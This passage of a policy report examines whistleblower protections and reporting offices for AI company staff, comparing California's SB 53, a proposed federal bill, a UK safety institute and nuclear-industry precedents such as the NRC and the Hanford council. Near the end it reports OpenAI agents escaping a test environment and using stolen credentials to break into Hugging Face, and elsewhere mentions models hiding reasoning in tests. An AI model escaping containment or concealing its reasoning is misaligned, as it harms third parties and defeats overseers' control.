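California's Office of Emergency Services separately collects reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. An employee could write to it, but SB 53's ban on retaliation does not name the office as a recipient of protected reports. California's older whistleblower law would protect her only if the incident broke a law. If it did not, she might have no protection for reporting to this office instead of the agency that handles whistleblowers.

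From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about employees' disclosures. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for safety incidents. Both must leave out details that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The EU has not published even a count of such disclosures.

The Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks SB 53 for up to $1 million per violation. An employee's report of a breach can therefore lead to a penalty, but this power doesn't help much with a danger that breaks no rule. The act sets no deadline for replying to the employee, and it is not the job of the Attorney General's lawyers to help her decide what to do. They would also have to find technical experts before they could judge a disputed test.

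Legislators narrowed the group that SB 53 protects before passing it. LawAI thought the coverage in an earlier version, which included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, was close to ideal. The final act covers only employees whose work involves managing serious risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. A contractor who ran the missing cyberattack test probably has no claim under the final act, though they would have had a clear one under the earlier version.

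### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a proposed federal law, would protect more people and a wider range of disclosures than SB 53. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report violations of federal law connected with AI, an inadequate response to a "substantial and specific danger", including one to national security, or a security lapse that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. They would need only a reasonable belief that they are right.

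Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in to illustrate the difference between current law and the bill. An employee who had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government body might have had no protection under current law. The bill would probably have covered her, provided she could show that the company's response was inadequate.

Anyone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. Employees could not waive these rights by contract or be required by one to go to arbitration first. Gitau and colleagues note that employees would have to show only that their disclosure contributed to the company's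 action.

Employees would enforce these rights after a dispute, and the bill does not create an office to receive reports or advise anyone. It protects disclosures to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the US Attorney General and Congress. But frontier AI has no dedicated federal regulator, so an employee would have to choose among agencies that may know little about AI. LawAI argues that a federal AI whistleblower law should set up a formal reporting process. Congress has done this in its laws for railway and road transport workers, which direct agencies to create a way to report security problems.

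LawAI suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as a natural host, if the government kept the reporting requirements for AI developers that the bureau then administered. As a compromise for companies worried about leaks, it also suggested that the law could protect reports of any substantial danger, but only if employees made them to one office that handles secrets securely. Employees would be poorly protected if that office lost its funding or independence, so they would need at least one other protected recipient, such as a congressional committee.

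The bill's list of protected recipients also may not cover an ombudsperson. Inside a company, the bill protects reports to a supervisor or to someone the employee reasonably believes can investigate the misconduct or act to address it. An organisational ombuds can't investigate, and a company could dispute that coaching an employee counts as action. Outside the company, it is unclear whether the list covers an industry-wide office or a safety institute without regulatory power. Adding a sentence that names these offices as protected recipients would fix this.

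Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill does not cover violations of state law. An employee who reported that her company had breached SB 53 would get no federal protection unless the facts also involved a federal violation or a substantial danger. Most of the new rules for frontier developers come from states, so the bill leaves out many of the breaches that staff are likely to see.

The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance of a vote. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*,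 were still comparing the House-passed defence bill with a Senate committee's version. It is still unclear whether any final text will include the whistleblower amendment.

### Evidence from 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, proposed a government office that would go further than the federal bill. It would receive tips from the whole industry, investigate them, and offer whistleblowers protection and money. To learn what might persuade people to come forward, Beri and Baker drew a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. The two researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports, and recorded 58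 details.

Their main results were these:

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had at least a partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Feared retaliation before reporting | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
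| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Beri and Baker gave a range where the sources left a detail unclear. They counted every unclear case as a no for the lower figure and as a yes for the upper one.

The sample leans heavily towards people who became famous. Beri and Baker acknowledge that anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to appear on such lists, so the 13% is almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general. All 30 also got their information out, so the sample leaves out people who reported and were ignored, as well as those who said nothing, although the researchers did look for evidence about silent colleagues. The study shows that many of those who went ahead had been afraid, and that their fear was often justified, but it can't show how many people stay silent because they fear retaliation.

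The cases also differ from those an AI office would see. Most involved organisations with more than 10,000 employees, and in 80% the wrongdoing was ongoing. Wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Reporting within a year would be quick for a long-running fraud, but could be too late for a concern about a model due for release next month.

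Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. They want whistleblowers to receive a large share of any penalty, and penalties high enough to cancel the gain from breaking the law. They also want a ban on retaliation, enforced proactively if possible, and witness protection for people who face threats of violence. At least four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. Whistleblowers should be able to submit tips anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform, and the office should have strong cybersecurity. It would need enough staff and money to process tips, publicity and mandatory training to make people aware of it, and public endorsements to build trust. It could also include an advice body to help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

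Money motivated only 27% of the whistleblowers, but just four had used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker therefore rely more on outside research and on the SEC, which pays 10 to 30% of the penalty that results from a tip. They suggest a higher share for AI because the careers at stake are so lucrative. The share alone may not be enough in California, where SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. Thirty per cent of that would be $300,000, well below the median annual pay for an Anthropic engineer in the self-reported figures. A whistleblower would also receive nothing if the company had broken no law, because there would be no penalty.

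A reward could also distort the advice an office gives. An official helping someone judge a concern should be free to conclude that it is not serious, and the person should want to hear that. But someone hoping for a share of a penalty has a reason to make the case sound stronger. A regulator that offers rewards should keep them out of the advice body and discuss them only once a formal report is ready.

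The SEC's experience supports the recommendation on staffing. The agency received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, when 47 whistleblowers received awards. Critics put the team that sifts these tips at only 30 to 50 people, or roughly 500 to 830 tips each. An AI office would get far fewer tips, but each might take days of expert work. Doubt about whether anyone would act deterred the whistleblowers about as often as fear of retaliation did, so an office that took months to read tips would soon stop receiving them.

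### An AI safety institute as host

An AI safety institute would start with more relevant knowledge than most regulators. The UK AI Security Institute has about 100 staff from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star, describes how they test whether models will help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested, and they share their results so that the developers can fix the problems.

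The institute can also test some models before their public release. In April 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. This access could be valuable to an ombudsperson. If the engineer told the institute about the skipped cyberattack test, its staff could run one on the final version as part of their normal work and give the company the result, without having to mention a complaint or ask who had approved the shortcut.

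Hearing from insiders would also suit the institute's mission, which the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes as minimising surprise from advances in AI. An employee who knows that a test was badly designed, or that a model behaved differently in training, can tell the institute where to look.

However, the companies provide access voluntarily. The institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't receive information about how companies train their best models. If the engineer's concern were about training, or about pressure on a safety team, the researchers might have nothing to test. A company that suspected the institute of collecting complaints could also offer less access next time. Even without such a threat, officials who depend on the companies' goodwill may hesitate to ask awkward questions. The office could come to favour the companies' interests,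 a problem known as capture, without receiving any of their money.

Some of the institute's staff came from OpenAI and Google. That experience helps them judge a concern, but it also means they may have worked with the person who raised it or the manager who dismissed it. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. An ombudsperson's office would need similar rules on shareholdings, and a way for people who raise concerns to ask that a particular official not see their file.

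The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would be a weaker host. It also tests models and works with companies by agreement, but was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026. The UK government has backed its institute with £360 million, a much larger sum, though not an annual figure and so not directly comparable. If an ombudsperson's office cost the $10 million a year estimated earlier for an industry-wide body with 20 staff, it would use up the American centre's whole budget.

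### Protection for reports to the UK institute

UK whistleblower law fits AI concerns better than most US law does. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers information that a worker reasonably believes shows a crime, a breached legal duty, or a danger to someone's health or safety, provided the worker also reasonably believes that disclosing it is in the public interest. The Act could therefore protect a researcher in Google DeepMind's London office who reported a dangerous model, even if no rule had been broken.

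The conditions for legal protection still depend on who receives the report. The government keeps a list of "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, to whom workers can report matters within each body's field. A worker who reports to one must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. A worker who goes to an outside body not on the list must usually meet stricter conditions, such as having already told the employer or having reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

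There seems to be no published proposal to add the AI Security Institute to the list of prescribed persons. Ministers could do so by order, without a new Act of Parliament. Staff would then know where they could take a concern, and the institute would have to publish an annual report on the disclosures it received. But the order would not let the institute demand documents or delay a release, and companies could still reduce its access to models.

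The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a more drastic scheme, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban the development of AI able to overpower the state's defences. Ministers would have six months to set up secure, anonymised channels for people to report offences to a law enforcement authority. People who reported in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent a breach would be immune from prosecution, and retaliating against them would be a crime. The draft gives the institute no role in this. A channel to law enforcement may suit someone who has seen a crime, but it would probably put off a researcher who only wants to know whether her worry is reasonable.

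ControlAI has called for an independent AI regulator that would build on the institute. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports that the government planned to put the institute at arm's length from ministers and make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. By August 2026, ministers were still only considering regulation. Binding commitments would let the institute do more with an employee's report, because breaking a promise about testing would be illegal.

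### Separating advice from enforcement

An employee who asks a regulator for advice may set off an investigation she doesn't want. If she describes a breach of the AI Act to the EU AI Office, the office has to pursue it, and she can't take the information back. Even if she writes anonymously, the investigators' first question could expose her if only five people knew about the breach. An adviser outside the enforcement team could help her think through whether to report and leave the decision to her.

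Some employees also have to worry about their own conduct. Between 20 and 33% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had been complicit in the wrongdoing they reported. An engineer who signed off the incomplete tests may not want to describe them to an official who could use her account as evidence. Pilots had a similar reason to prefer reporting to NASA rather than the FAA, though AI employees may face less personal risk because the AI Act's fines fall mainly on companies.

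Keeping complaint handling separate from testing would also protect a safety institute's testing. Companies give the institute's testers access partly because they can't punish the companies. If the testers also took complaints and built cases, lawyers would start attending technical meetings and engineers would say less. The institute could gain a few reports but lose information about many models.

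But advice is of little use if nobody can act on it. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) treats an agency with the power to act as at least as important as legal protection. Beri and Baker's figures on doubt also support this view. An employee who has finally decided to speak may not want to discuss her options and then be referred to another office, where she has to explain everything again. Each referral also takes time and gives one more person a chance to identify her.

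Expertise is also hard to divide, because few governments could hire enough specialists for two separate teams. *Tony Blair Institute AI Safety Work* argues for a national laboratory to serve as the "brain" of an AI regulator, on the grounds that controlling AI will remain a research problem and requires researchers and regulators to work unusually closely together. The US nuclear regulator both takes safety reports and can enforce its rules, so a combined office is at least workable in an industry with detailed regulations.

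A harder objection is that an employee might refuse to let the office pass a warning on. A public official might then know that a company was about to release a dangerous model, but have promised not to tell the regulator. The usual exception to confidentiality, for imminent serious harm, might not apply. A wider exception would reassure the public but make employees less willing to talk. The office would have to publish the exception in plain language and explain it to employees before they disclosed anything that could trigger it.

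A small advice team could sit inside the safety institute, with its own manager and records that neither the institute's testers nor the regulator could open. The testers could answer the team's technical questions without learning which company was involved. If the employee consented, the team would send the regulator a report that already included an expert assessment, so that investigators could start work the same day. The regulator would need the power to demand the company's test records and a deadline that fell before the model's launch.

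This arrangement would be easiest to build in Europe, where a regulator already has a law to enforce. In Britain, the advisers could draw on the institute's expertise but would have no frontier AI regulator to report to. In the United States, they could report a breach of SB 53 to California's Attorney General. If the danger didn't involve a breach of the law, they could help the engineer contact a member of Congress, who could ask the company questions but could not make it repeat the test before the launch.

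## Nuclear safety: the regulator's allegation program and employee concerns programs

Workers at a US nuclear plant can raise a safety concern without going through their managers. They can take it to the company's employee concerns program or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. The NRC calls each report an allegation. Both the program and the NRC investigate concerns and keep records, so neither is an ombudsperson. But unlike NASA's aviation system, both take complaints about management decisions and usually give the person who complained an answer.

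### Employee concerns programs

Dan Stoddard, chief nuclear officer of Dominion Energy, described how workers at the company's Millstone plant can raise concerns in The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). Workers report faulty equipment or procedures through a corrective action program. If they don't want to go through their managers, they can use the employee concerns program or go straight to the NRC. Stoddard said every nuclear plant has a concerns program. *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, says only some plants have one.

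The obvious weakness of these programs is that the employer controls them. Jonathan Brock, a University of Washington professor who mediated whistleblower disputes at a nuclear site for many years, found that employees often distrust them for this reason. In *Filling in the Holes in Whistleblower Protection Systems* (2013), Brock also argued that most such programs lack the mandate and tools to address all the issues behind a dispute. He named plants under the NRC as a consistent exception. This is likely in part because the NRC checks on the programs. Its inspectors ask workers whether they would use them, and its allegation staff compare trends with the people who run the programs.

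### One allegation, from first call to closing letter

Suppose a maintenance engineer at a reactor believes that a colleague signed off on a valve test that nobody did. She can call, email or write to the NRC, or speak to any of its employees. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) defines an allegation as an unverified assertion of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity the agency regulates. She doesn't have to prove anything or name a broken rule, and staff must accept any concern that fits the definition.

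The regulator's staff won't accept information off the record. If a caller won't leave contact details, staff note the number on the caller display, tell the caller they have it, and ask whether they may use it in an emergency.

Whoever takes the call should pass the allegation to a coordinator within five days. If it points to an urgent danger, which the NRC calls an overriding safety issue, managers can act before a review board meets. Otherwise the board normally meets within 30 days. A senior manager chairs the board, which also includes the coordinator and at least one person from the responsible office. An investigator and a lawyer should attend if someone may have broken the rules deliberately. The board judges how serious the concern is, assigns the work, sets estimated completion times and records its reasons. The engineer should also get a letter within 30 days that restates her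 concern, so she can check that the agency understood it.

The board can choose one or more ways to check the claim:

- NRC technical staff can inspect the valve and its test records.

- The Office of Investigations can look into whether her colleague falsified the signature.

- The board can ask the operator to examine the matter and report back in writing.

NRC policy favours asking the operator about an allegation whenever possible and appropriate, because the operator is responsible for safety and can reach the equipment and staff quickly. Except in an emergency, the board generally does not ask if the question would reveal who complained or could compromise an investigation or inspection. It also does not ask if the allegation is against the senior managers who would receive the question. When it does ask, it tells the operator how qualified and independent it expects the reviewers to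 be. The operator must also justify how many people it interviewed and how many records it sampled.

In 2009 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to an earlier version of this policy, which told staff to refer "as many allegations as possible" to the operator. POGO wanted them to refer as few as possible. The current wording is more cautious, and the rules on independence address part of the objection. But the engineer's concern still goes back to the company she chose not to trust, and dissent is often lost this way.

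If the case is still open after six months, the board normally meets again, and then about every four months. Staff must also evaluate an allegation before any licensing decision it affects.

The NRC aims to resolve allegations within 180 days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*. When it finishes, it writes to the engineer to explain the scope of its work and its findings. She can reply if she thinks the NRC has missed something. If the matter involves plant security, she may learn very little, even if she was right.

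### When the NRC reveals a name

The NRC tries hard to keep the engineer's identity from her employer. It will neither confirm nor deny that she made an allegation. Inspectors who work on the case usually don't know who she is, and their reports should not mention that an allegation prompted the inspection.

But staff have to tell her that this protection has limits. The NRC may disclose her name to deal with an urgent danger, comply with a court order or freedom of information law, inform Congress or another agency, or investigate wrongdoing. It may also do so if she has compromised her own anonymity, for example by going public. A source who is afraid can ask for a formal confidentiality agreement, which offers stronger protection but still has exceptions. If she refuses that too and withholds relevant information, the NRC can consider a subpoena, provided it knows how to reach her.

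When a worker alleges retaliation, the NRC always gives the employer the worker's name, because it can't ask why a company demoted someone, for example, without identifying that person.

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act bans nuclear employers from punishing workers who raise safety concerns. The Department of Labor can order an employer to reinstate a worker and pay lost wages if the worker complains in writing within 180 days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can penalise the company but can't order reinstatement. The NRC normally offers both sides mediation before it investigates, but this doesn't pause the 180-day deadline for complaining to the Department of Labor.

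If the worker and the company settle, the NRC drops the matter, as long as its lawyers find no clause that would stop the worker from raising concerns in future. That review would have caught the exit agreements OpenAI used until 2024. But when a case settles, the regulator and the worker's colleagues never find out whether the company retaliated.

### How many allegations the NRC confirms

The NRC received 268 allegations in 2023 and 261 in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Each usually contains one to three concerns. The agency substantiated 18% of the reactor allegations it closed in 2024, the lowest share in five years, after a peak of 26% in 2023. Over the five years, it substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about nuclear materials, a category that includes fuel plants and medical sources.

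An AI office should therefore expect most concerns to go unconfirmed. At the reactor rate, an office that received a dozen concerns a year would confirm two or three. Some of the rest may be correct but too vague to check. An anonymous complaint about the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, for example, gave inspectors too little to work with. The nuclear figures also include cases that companies reported about their own staff, which made up 48% of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024.

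Workers who allege retaliation rarely get a finding in their favour. Of the 2024 claims from reactor workers, 41% set out enough facts to justify an investigation. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had upheld none of the 2024 claims, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of those that had closed, 83% ended when the worker withdrew after the NRC had offered mediation or an investigation. The agency offered mediation 18 times in 2024, and both sides accepted eight times. Some workers may have withdrawn because they had found another job or lost patience, but the totals don't include their reasons.

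The number of allegations is useful in another way. The NRC updates its counts for each site every month, and it treats a sudden rise as a possible sign that workers no longer trust their managers. These are the figures for four plants from the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which counts allegations from everyone outside the agency:

| Plant | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
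|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Lucie, Florida | 5 | 4 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Quad Cities, Illinois | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Palisades, Michigan | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Millstone, Connecticut | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The median nuclear site had three allegations from its own workforce in 2024. The NRC looks more closely at a two-reactor site when its count exceeds three times the median, or nine that year. Only Saint Lucie and Quad Cities passed that threshold. At Quad Cities, inspectors interviewed 179 people and concluded that staff felt free to speak up.

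At Saint Lucie, a specialist NRC team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors, and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to take safety concerns up the chain of command. Another team spoke to 12 people from other departments, who weren't afraid of retaliation but were mostly hesitant to take a nuclear safety concern to the employee concerns program. Many of the people the program was meant for avoided it, and the NRC found out because employees came to it instead. Inspectors returned in December 2024 and March 2025 and reported no new problems on the second visit. Allegations have fallen since then, which fits that finding, but the number could also fall because people have given up on raising concerns.

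### Millstone

Millstone's low numbers would have been surprising in the 1990s. Northeast Utilities, which then owned the plant, had a safety concerns program that engineers had used. A partly redacted NRC record describes one engineer who was worried about spent fuel, the used fuel that a reactor keeps under water until it cools. He wrote to an executive that he was not satisfied with the company's answers and might go to the NRC, but indicated that an independent review team might satisfy him. He concluded that the company's task force wasn't addressing his concerns, and then took them to the safety concerns program and the NRC.

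His experience was part of a wider pattern. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, separate investigations by the owner, an outside contractor and the NRC found that safety problems had built up because workers feared retaliation for reporting them. The engineers had used the proper channels for years before anyone with power over the company acted. According to the State of Connecticut, a Connecticut advisory council's concerns included the failure of both the company and the NRC to respond to employees in time.

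In August 1996 the NRC ordered independent checks on whether the company was correcting faults in the plant's design and operation. On 24 October it issued the *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), which dealt with employees' concerns. An NRC review published the same day attributed the continuing problems to the work environment and management failures (NRC, 1996). Before it could restart any of Millstone's three reactors, the company had to submit a plan for resolving workers' concerns and protecting the people who raised them. The order also required it to hire an outside monitor (NRC, 1998).

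The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants as the monitor, and the NRC approved the choice. The monitor's team could not include anyone who had worked directly on Millstone, and the NRC had to approve the team's qualifications and plan. The team had to send its findings to the company and the NRC at the same time. William Saunders wanted the same arrangement for reports from AI staff.

The monitor's job was to measure how well the company handled concerns, while the other order covered the state of the plant. The monitor audited the program's reviews of employees' concerns and its investigations of alleged retaliation, and tracked whether the company made the corrections it had promised. It also surveyed the workforce, which mattered because employees may be afraid to use a program even when its files are in order. Starting in May 1997, the consultants, the company and the NRC discussed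 progress at about a dozen public meetings near the plant.

According to the NRC (1999), its commissioners agreed on 19 May 1998 that the program and the working environment had improved enough to support restarting Unit 3, on condition that Little Harbor stayed. They lifted the order in early 1999. Commissioner Nils Diaz explained in the NRC's *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010* (1999) that the company had by then kept up its performance for seven months with little involvement from Little Harbor. Little Harbor continued to audit the company afterwards, and the NRC later carried out three inspections of its own in less than a year.

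Millstone is the best evidence that a regulator can repair an internal reporting office. But the NRC had unusual leverage because the reactors were shut. The company was paying for repairs while earning nothing from the reactors, and it came close to bankruptcy. The NRC also imposed a $2.1 million fine, then a record, but this was a minor expense by comparison. A company under less pressure might have hired the consultants and ignored them.

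The repair also took more than two years. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time, so a regulator would need to audit its reporting office before a crisis.

### The Hanford Concerns Council

Hanford, in Washington state, made material for nuclear weapons and is now a vast cleanup site. The US Department of Energy owns the site and contractors do the work, so the NRC's allegation program doesn't cover it as it would a power plant. In 1994, after a series of expensive and bitter whistleblower cases, contractors and whistleblower advocates agreed to set up an independent body. Brock was its first chair, and its co-founder Tom Carpenter was a lawyer at the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers.

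The council takes disputes about safety, health and the environment that nobody expects the usual channels to resolve. Its members normally include three people from the company, three from employee advocacy groups and three with no ties to Hanford, plus a neutral chair. They must not have been involved in the dispute. They interview the employee, managers and witnesses, read the documents, and bring in technical experts if they all agree on whom to use.

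Under the council's charter, members can recommend a solution only if they all agree. The company has promised in advance to carry out any recommendation, except in rare circumstances, but the employee may refuse it. While the council works, it can move the employee to another team, delay a performance review or put off a pending dismissal. Both sides suspend any legal action but keep the right to resume it, and the employee can leave the process at any time. The council stays in close contact with the employee throughout, sometimes daily.

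This council is closer to what the AI proposals describe than anything else in the nuclear industry. It gives confidential support and judges both the technical problem and the treatment of the employee, and the company has promised to act. The council also reports any violation of law it finds, so confidentiality doesn't keep a breach from the regulator.

Nearly 100 employees contacted the council in its early years. It took 40 cases and resolved them all, at an average cost of $62,000, according to the University of Washington. Brock reports that by 2013 it had received about 140 cases, taken around half and resolved all of those, meaning that both the company and the employee accepted the recommendation. Few of the agreements involved money, which he attributes to employees mostly wanting the problem fixed.

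These numbers come from the council's own records, and Brock helped create the council. It also chose its cases, turning away about half, so its 100% isn't comparable with the NRC's 22%. In a few cases the conflict started again after the settlement, often because the company's management had changed.

The council still looks attractive when compared with the cost of an ordinary legal dispute. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer on Hanford's waste treatment plant, warned in 2010 that technical problems were unresolved, including how to keep radioactive waste well mixed. A $6 million incentive payment to the contractors depended largely on resolving the mixing problem by the end of July. Common Dreams' *Nuclear Waste Site Whistleblower Vindicated* (2015) reports that a few days after he spoke up, his employers removed him from the project and had him escorted from the building. He lost his job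 15 months later. His case settled for $4.1 million after five years in court, while the council's first 40 cases cost about $2.5 million altogether.

His situation would be familiar to an AI safety researcher whose test results threaten a launch. The council might have kept him in his job while its members looked into the mixing problem, but only if his employer had signed the charter, because the council has no power over companies that haven't signed.

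The council depended on that consent throughout its history. It began as the Hanford Joint Council and later became the Hanford Concerns Council. By 2013 it had operated for 16 of the previous 18 years, and Brock doesn't explain the two-year break. Company, advocacy and neutral members reviewed its charter together, most prominently in 2004 and 2005. Brock acknowledges that the council's settlements become less stable whenever the employers, the advocates or the Department of Energy seem less than committed. Whatever caused the break, a voluntary body can close when its sponsors lose interest, and employees with open disputes have no say in the decision.

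Joining the council didn't permanently reform a contractor either. Washington River Protection Solutions largely adopted the recommendations of a 2010 expert panel on chemical vapours, which the council published, and Brock credits this with ending years of whistleblower cases about vapours. In 2014, federal officials ordered the same company to reinstate an environmental specialist and pay more than $220,000, after finding that it had fired the employee for raising safety concerns. That employee's complaint was about nuclear and environmental safety more generally, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Hanford nuclear facility contractor to reinstate worker*.

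### Davis-Besse

The company's records at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio contained information about a serious hazard, but this didn't lead to a repair. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining kept the reactor's pressurised cooling water from escaping through the hole.

Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid for years and had recorded them in the plant's problem-reporting system. The NRC had inspectors stationed at the site. In autumn 2001, NRC staff were worried about cracks in the tubes that pass through the lids of similar reactors, and they drafted an order that would have shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The company argued for more time, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the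 agency had made this decision partly to limit the company's costs.

Better protection for whistleblowers would not have been enough at Davis-Besse. People had written down the warning signs but had got used to them. The company also had a financial reason to keep the plant running, and the regulator gave weight to it. An AI company could make the same mistake if its staff kept recording small signs of deception in their models and each new release went well anyway. An office that receives concerns therefore needs someone to review old, unresolved ones together and ask whether they share a cause.

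### What AI has of the nuclear system

AI companies' hotlines and compliance teams are somewhat like nuclear employee concerns programs, but the AI industry mostly lacks an equivalent of the NRC's allegation program. No U.S. federal agency licenses frontier models or can enter a company to check how it treats an employee's warning. The EU AI Office's role is the closest to the NRC's.

The Millstone case suggests that a new regulator could start by auditing the reporting office. Its inspectors could read a sample of closed cases, check whether the company made the changes it promised, and survey staff confidentially. They would need some technical help to judge the hardest cases, but could learn a good deal without deciding whether any particular model was safe. If engineers at one company were much less willing to report a failed test than those at another, the regulator would know which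 company to examine more closely. A company could also volunteer for such an audit now and publish the results.

The regulator would have more trouble with the concerns themselves, because AI lacks detailed technical standards. The engineer at the reactor can compare the valve records with a written procedure and the conditions of the plant's licence. The AI engineer concerned about the skipped cyberattack test has much less to check it against. Her company may have promised to test the final version, but it can rewrite that promise. An inspector who agreed that the shortcut was dangerous might have no rule to cite.

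Companies can reasonably object that detailed rules would go out of date within months, since the best test for cyberattack skills in January may be useless by December. A regulator could therefore leave the choice of test to the company and set rules about how to use it. The rules could require a company to test the version it intends to release, keep all the results, and record who approved any exception and why. Those rules would change slowly, and breaches would be fairly easy to prove.

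AI also lacks resident inspectors with legal powers. The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants and tells them about open allegations at their site without naming the people who made them. An inspector who already plans to look at a set of valves can check the suspect valve without drawing attention to a complaint. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, even a reactor in the best performance category gets thousands of hours of inspection. Some AI companies now have outside evaluators stationed inside them, whom Anthropic has likened to resident bank examiners, but they are there under agreements with the companies.

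Inspecting AI companies in this way would be affordable. The NRC oversees 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies develop frontier models. A government could place several inspectors at each company with a small fraction of the effort it puts into overseeing nuclear power, although it would have to compete with those companies for qualified staff.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Reactors change slowly, so a corroded pipe will probably still be there when the NRC's review board meets after 30 days. An AI company may have released its model by then, so the NRC's usual timetable would be too slow to be useful for many AI concerns. The NRC's exception for urgent dangers and its rule about licensing decisions would be more helpful. An AI regulator could combine them, so that it had to answer any serious concern about an unreleased model before the company could release it.

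Companies would fear that a single disgruntled employee could then delay a launch. A regulator could reduce that risk by reading each concern within a day or two and letting the release go ahead unless the concern raised a specific, serious danger that the company couldn't answer. If concerns were substantiated at the same rate as in the nuclear industry, most would not be, though checking even the mistaken ones would take some time.

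Allegation counts by site would also be less useful for AI companies. The NRC can tell that 20 allegations from one workforce is unusual because it can compare dozens of similar plants. With only five or six AI companies of very different sizes, there is no normal number to compare against. The NRC doesn't publish separate figures for most of its small licensees, because an employer with few staff could more easily guess who had complained. An ombudsperson should be equally cautious about publishing figures for small AI safety teams.

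The largest difference between the two industries is how well they understand their hazards. Engineers broadly agree on how a reactor can fail, so they can usually settle a dispute about a valve by inspecting it. AI researchers disagree about whether a model hiding its reasoning in a test is a minor fault or an early sign of something catastrophic, so an inspector could confirm that the behaviour happened without settling how much it mattered. The Hanford council may be a better precedent than the NRC for such disputes, because its members had to agree on what to do even when they started with different views of the problem. However, each of the company's representatives could veto a recommendation. AI companies might accept such a council for disputes about how they had treated an employee, but they would probably veto any recommendation to delay a launch. The employee would then need a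 regulator with the power to order the delay.

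## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers and the evaluators stationed inside AI companies

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI was in a dispute with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom it had dismissed for mishandling sensitive information. They replied that they had acted within their jobs, which included talking to outside experts. The dispute would have suited a body like the Hanford council, but the AI industry has none. Less than two months later, OpenAI signed agreements that let four outside organisations work inside the company, with limits on what they can see and whom they can talk to.

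### From the Hugging Face break-in to the dismissals

The dispute goes back to July, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

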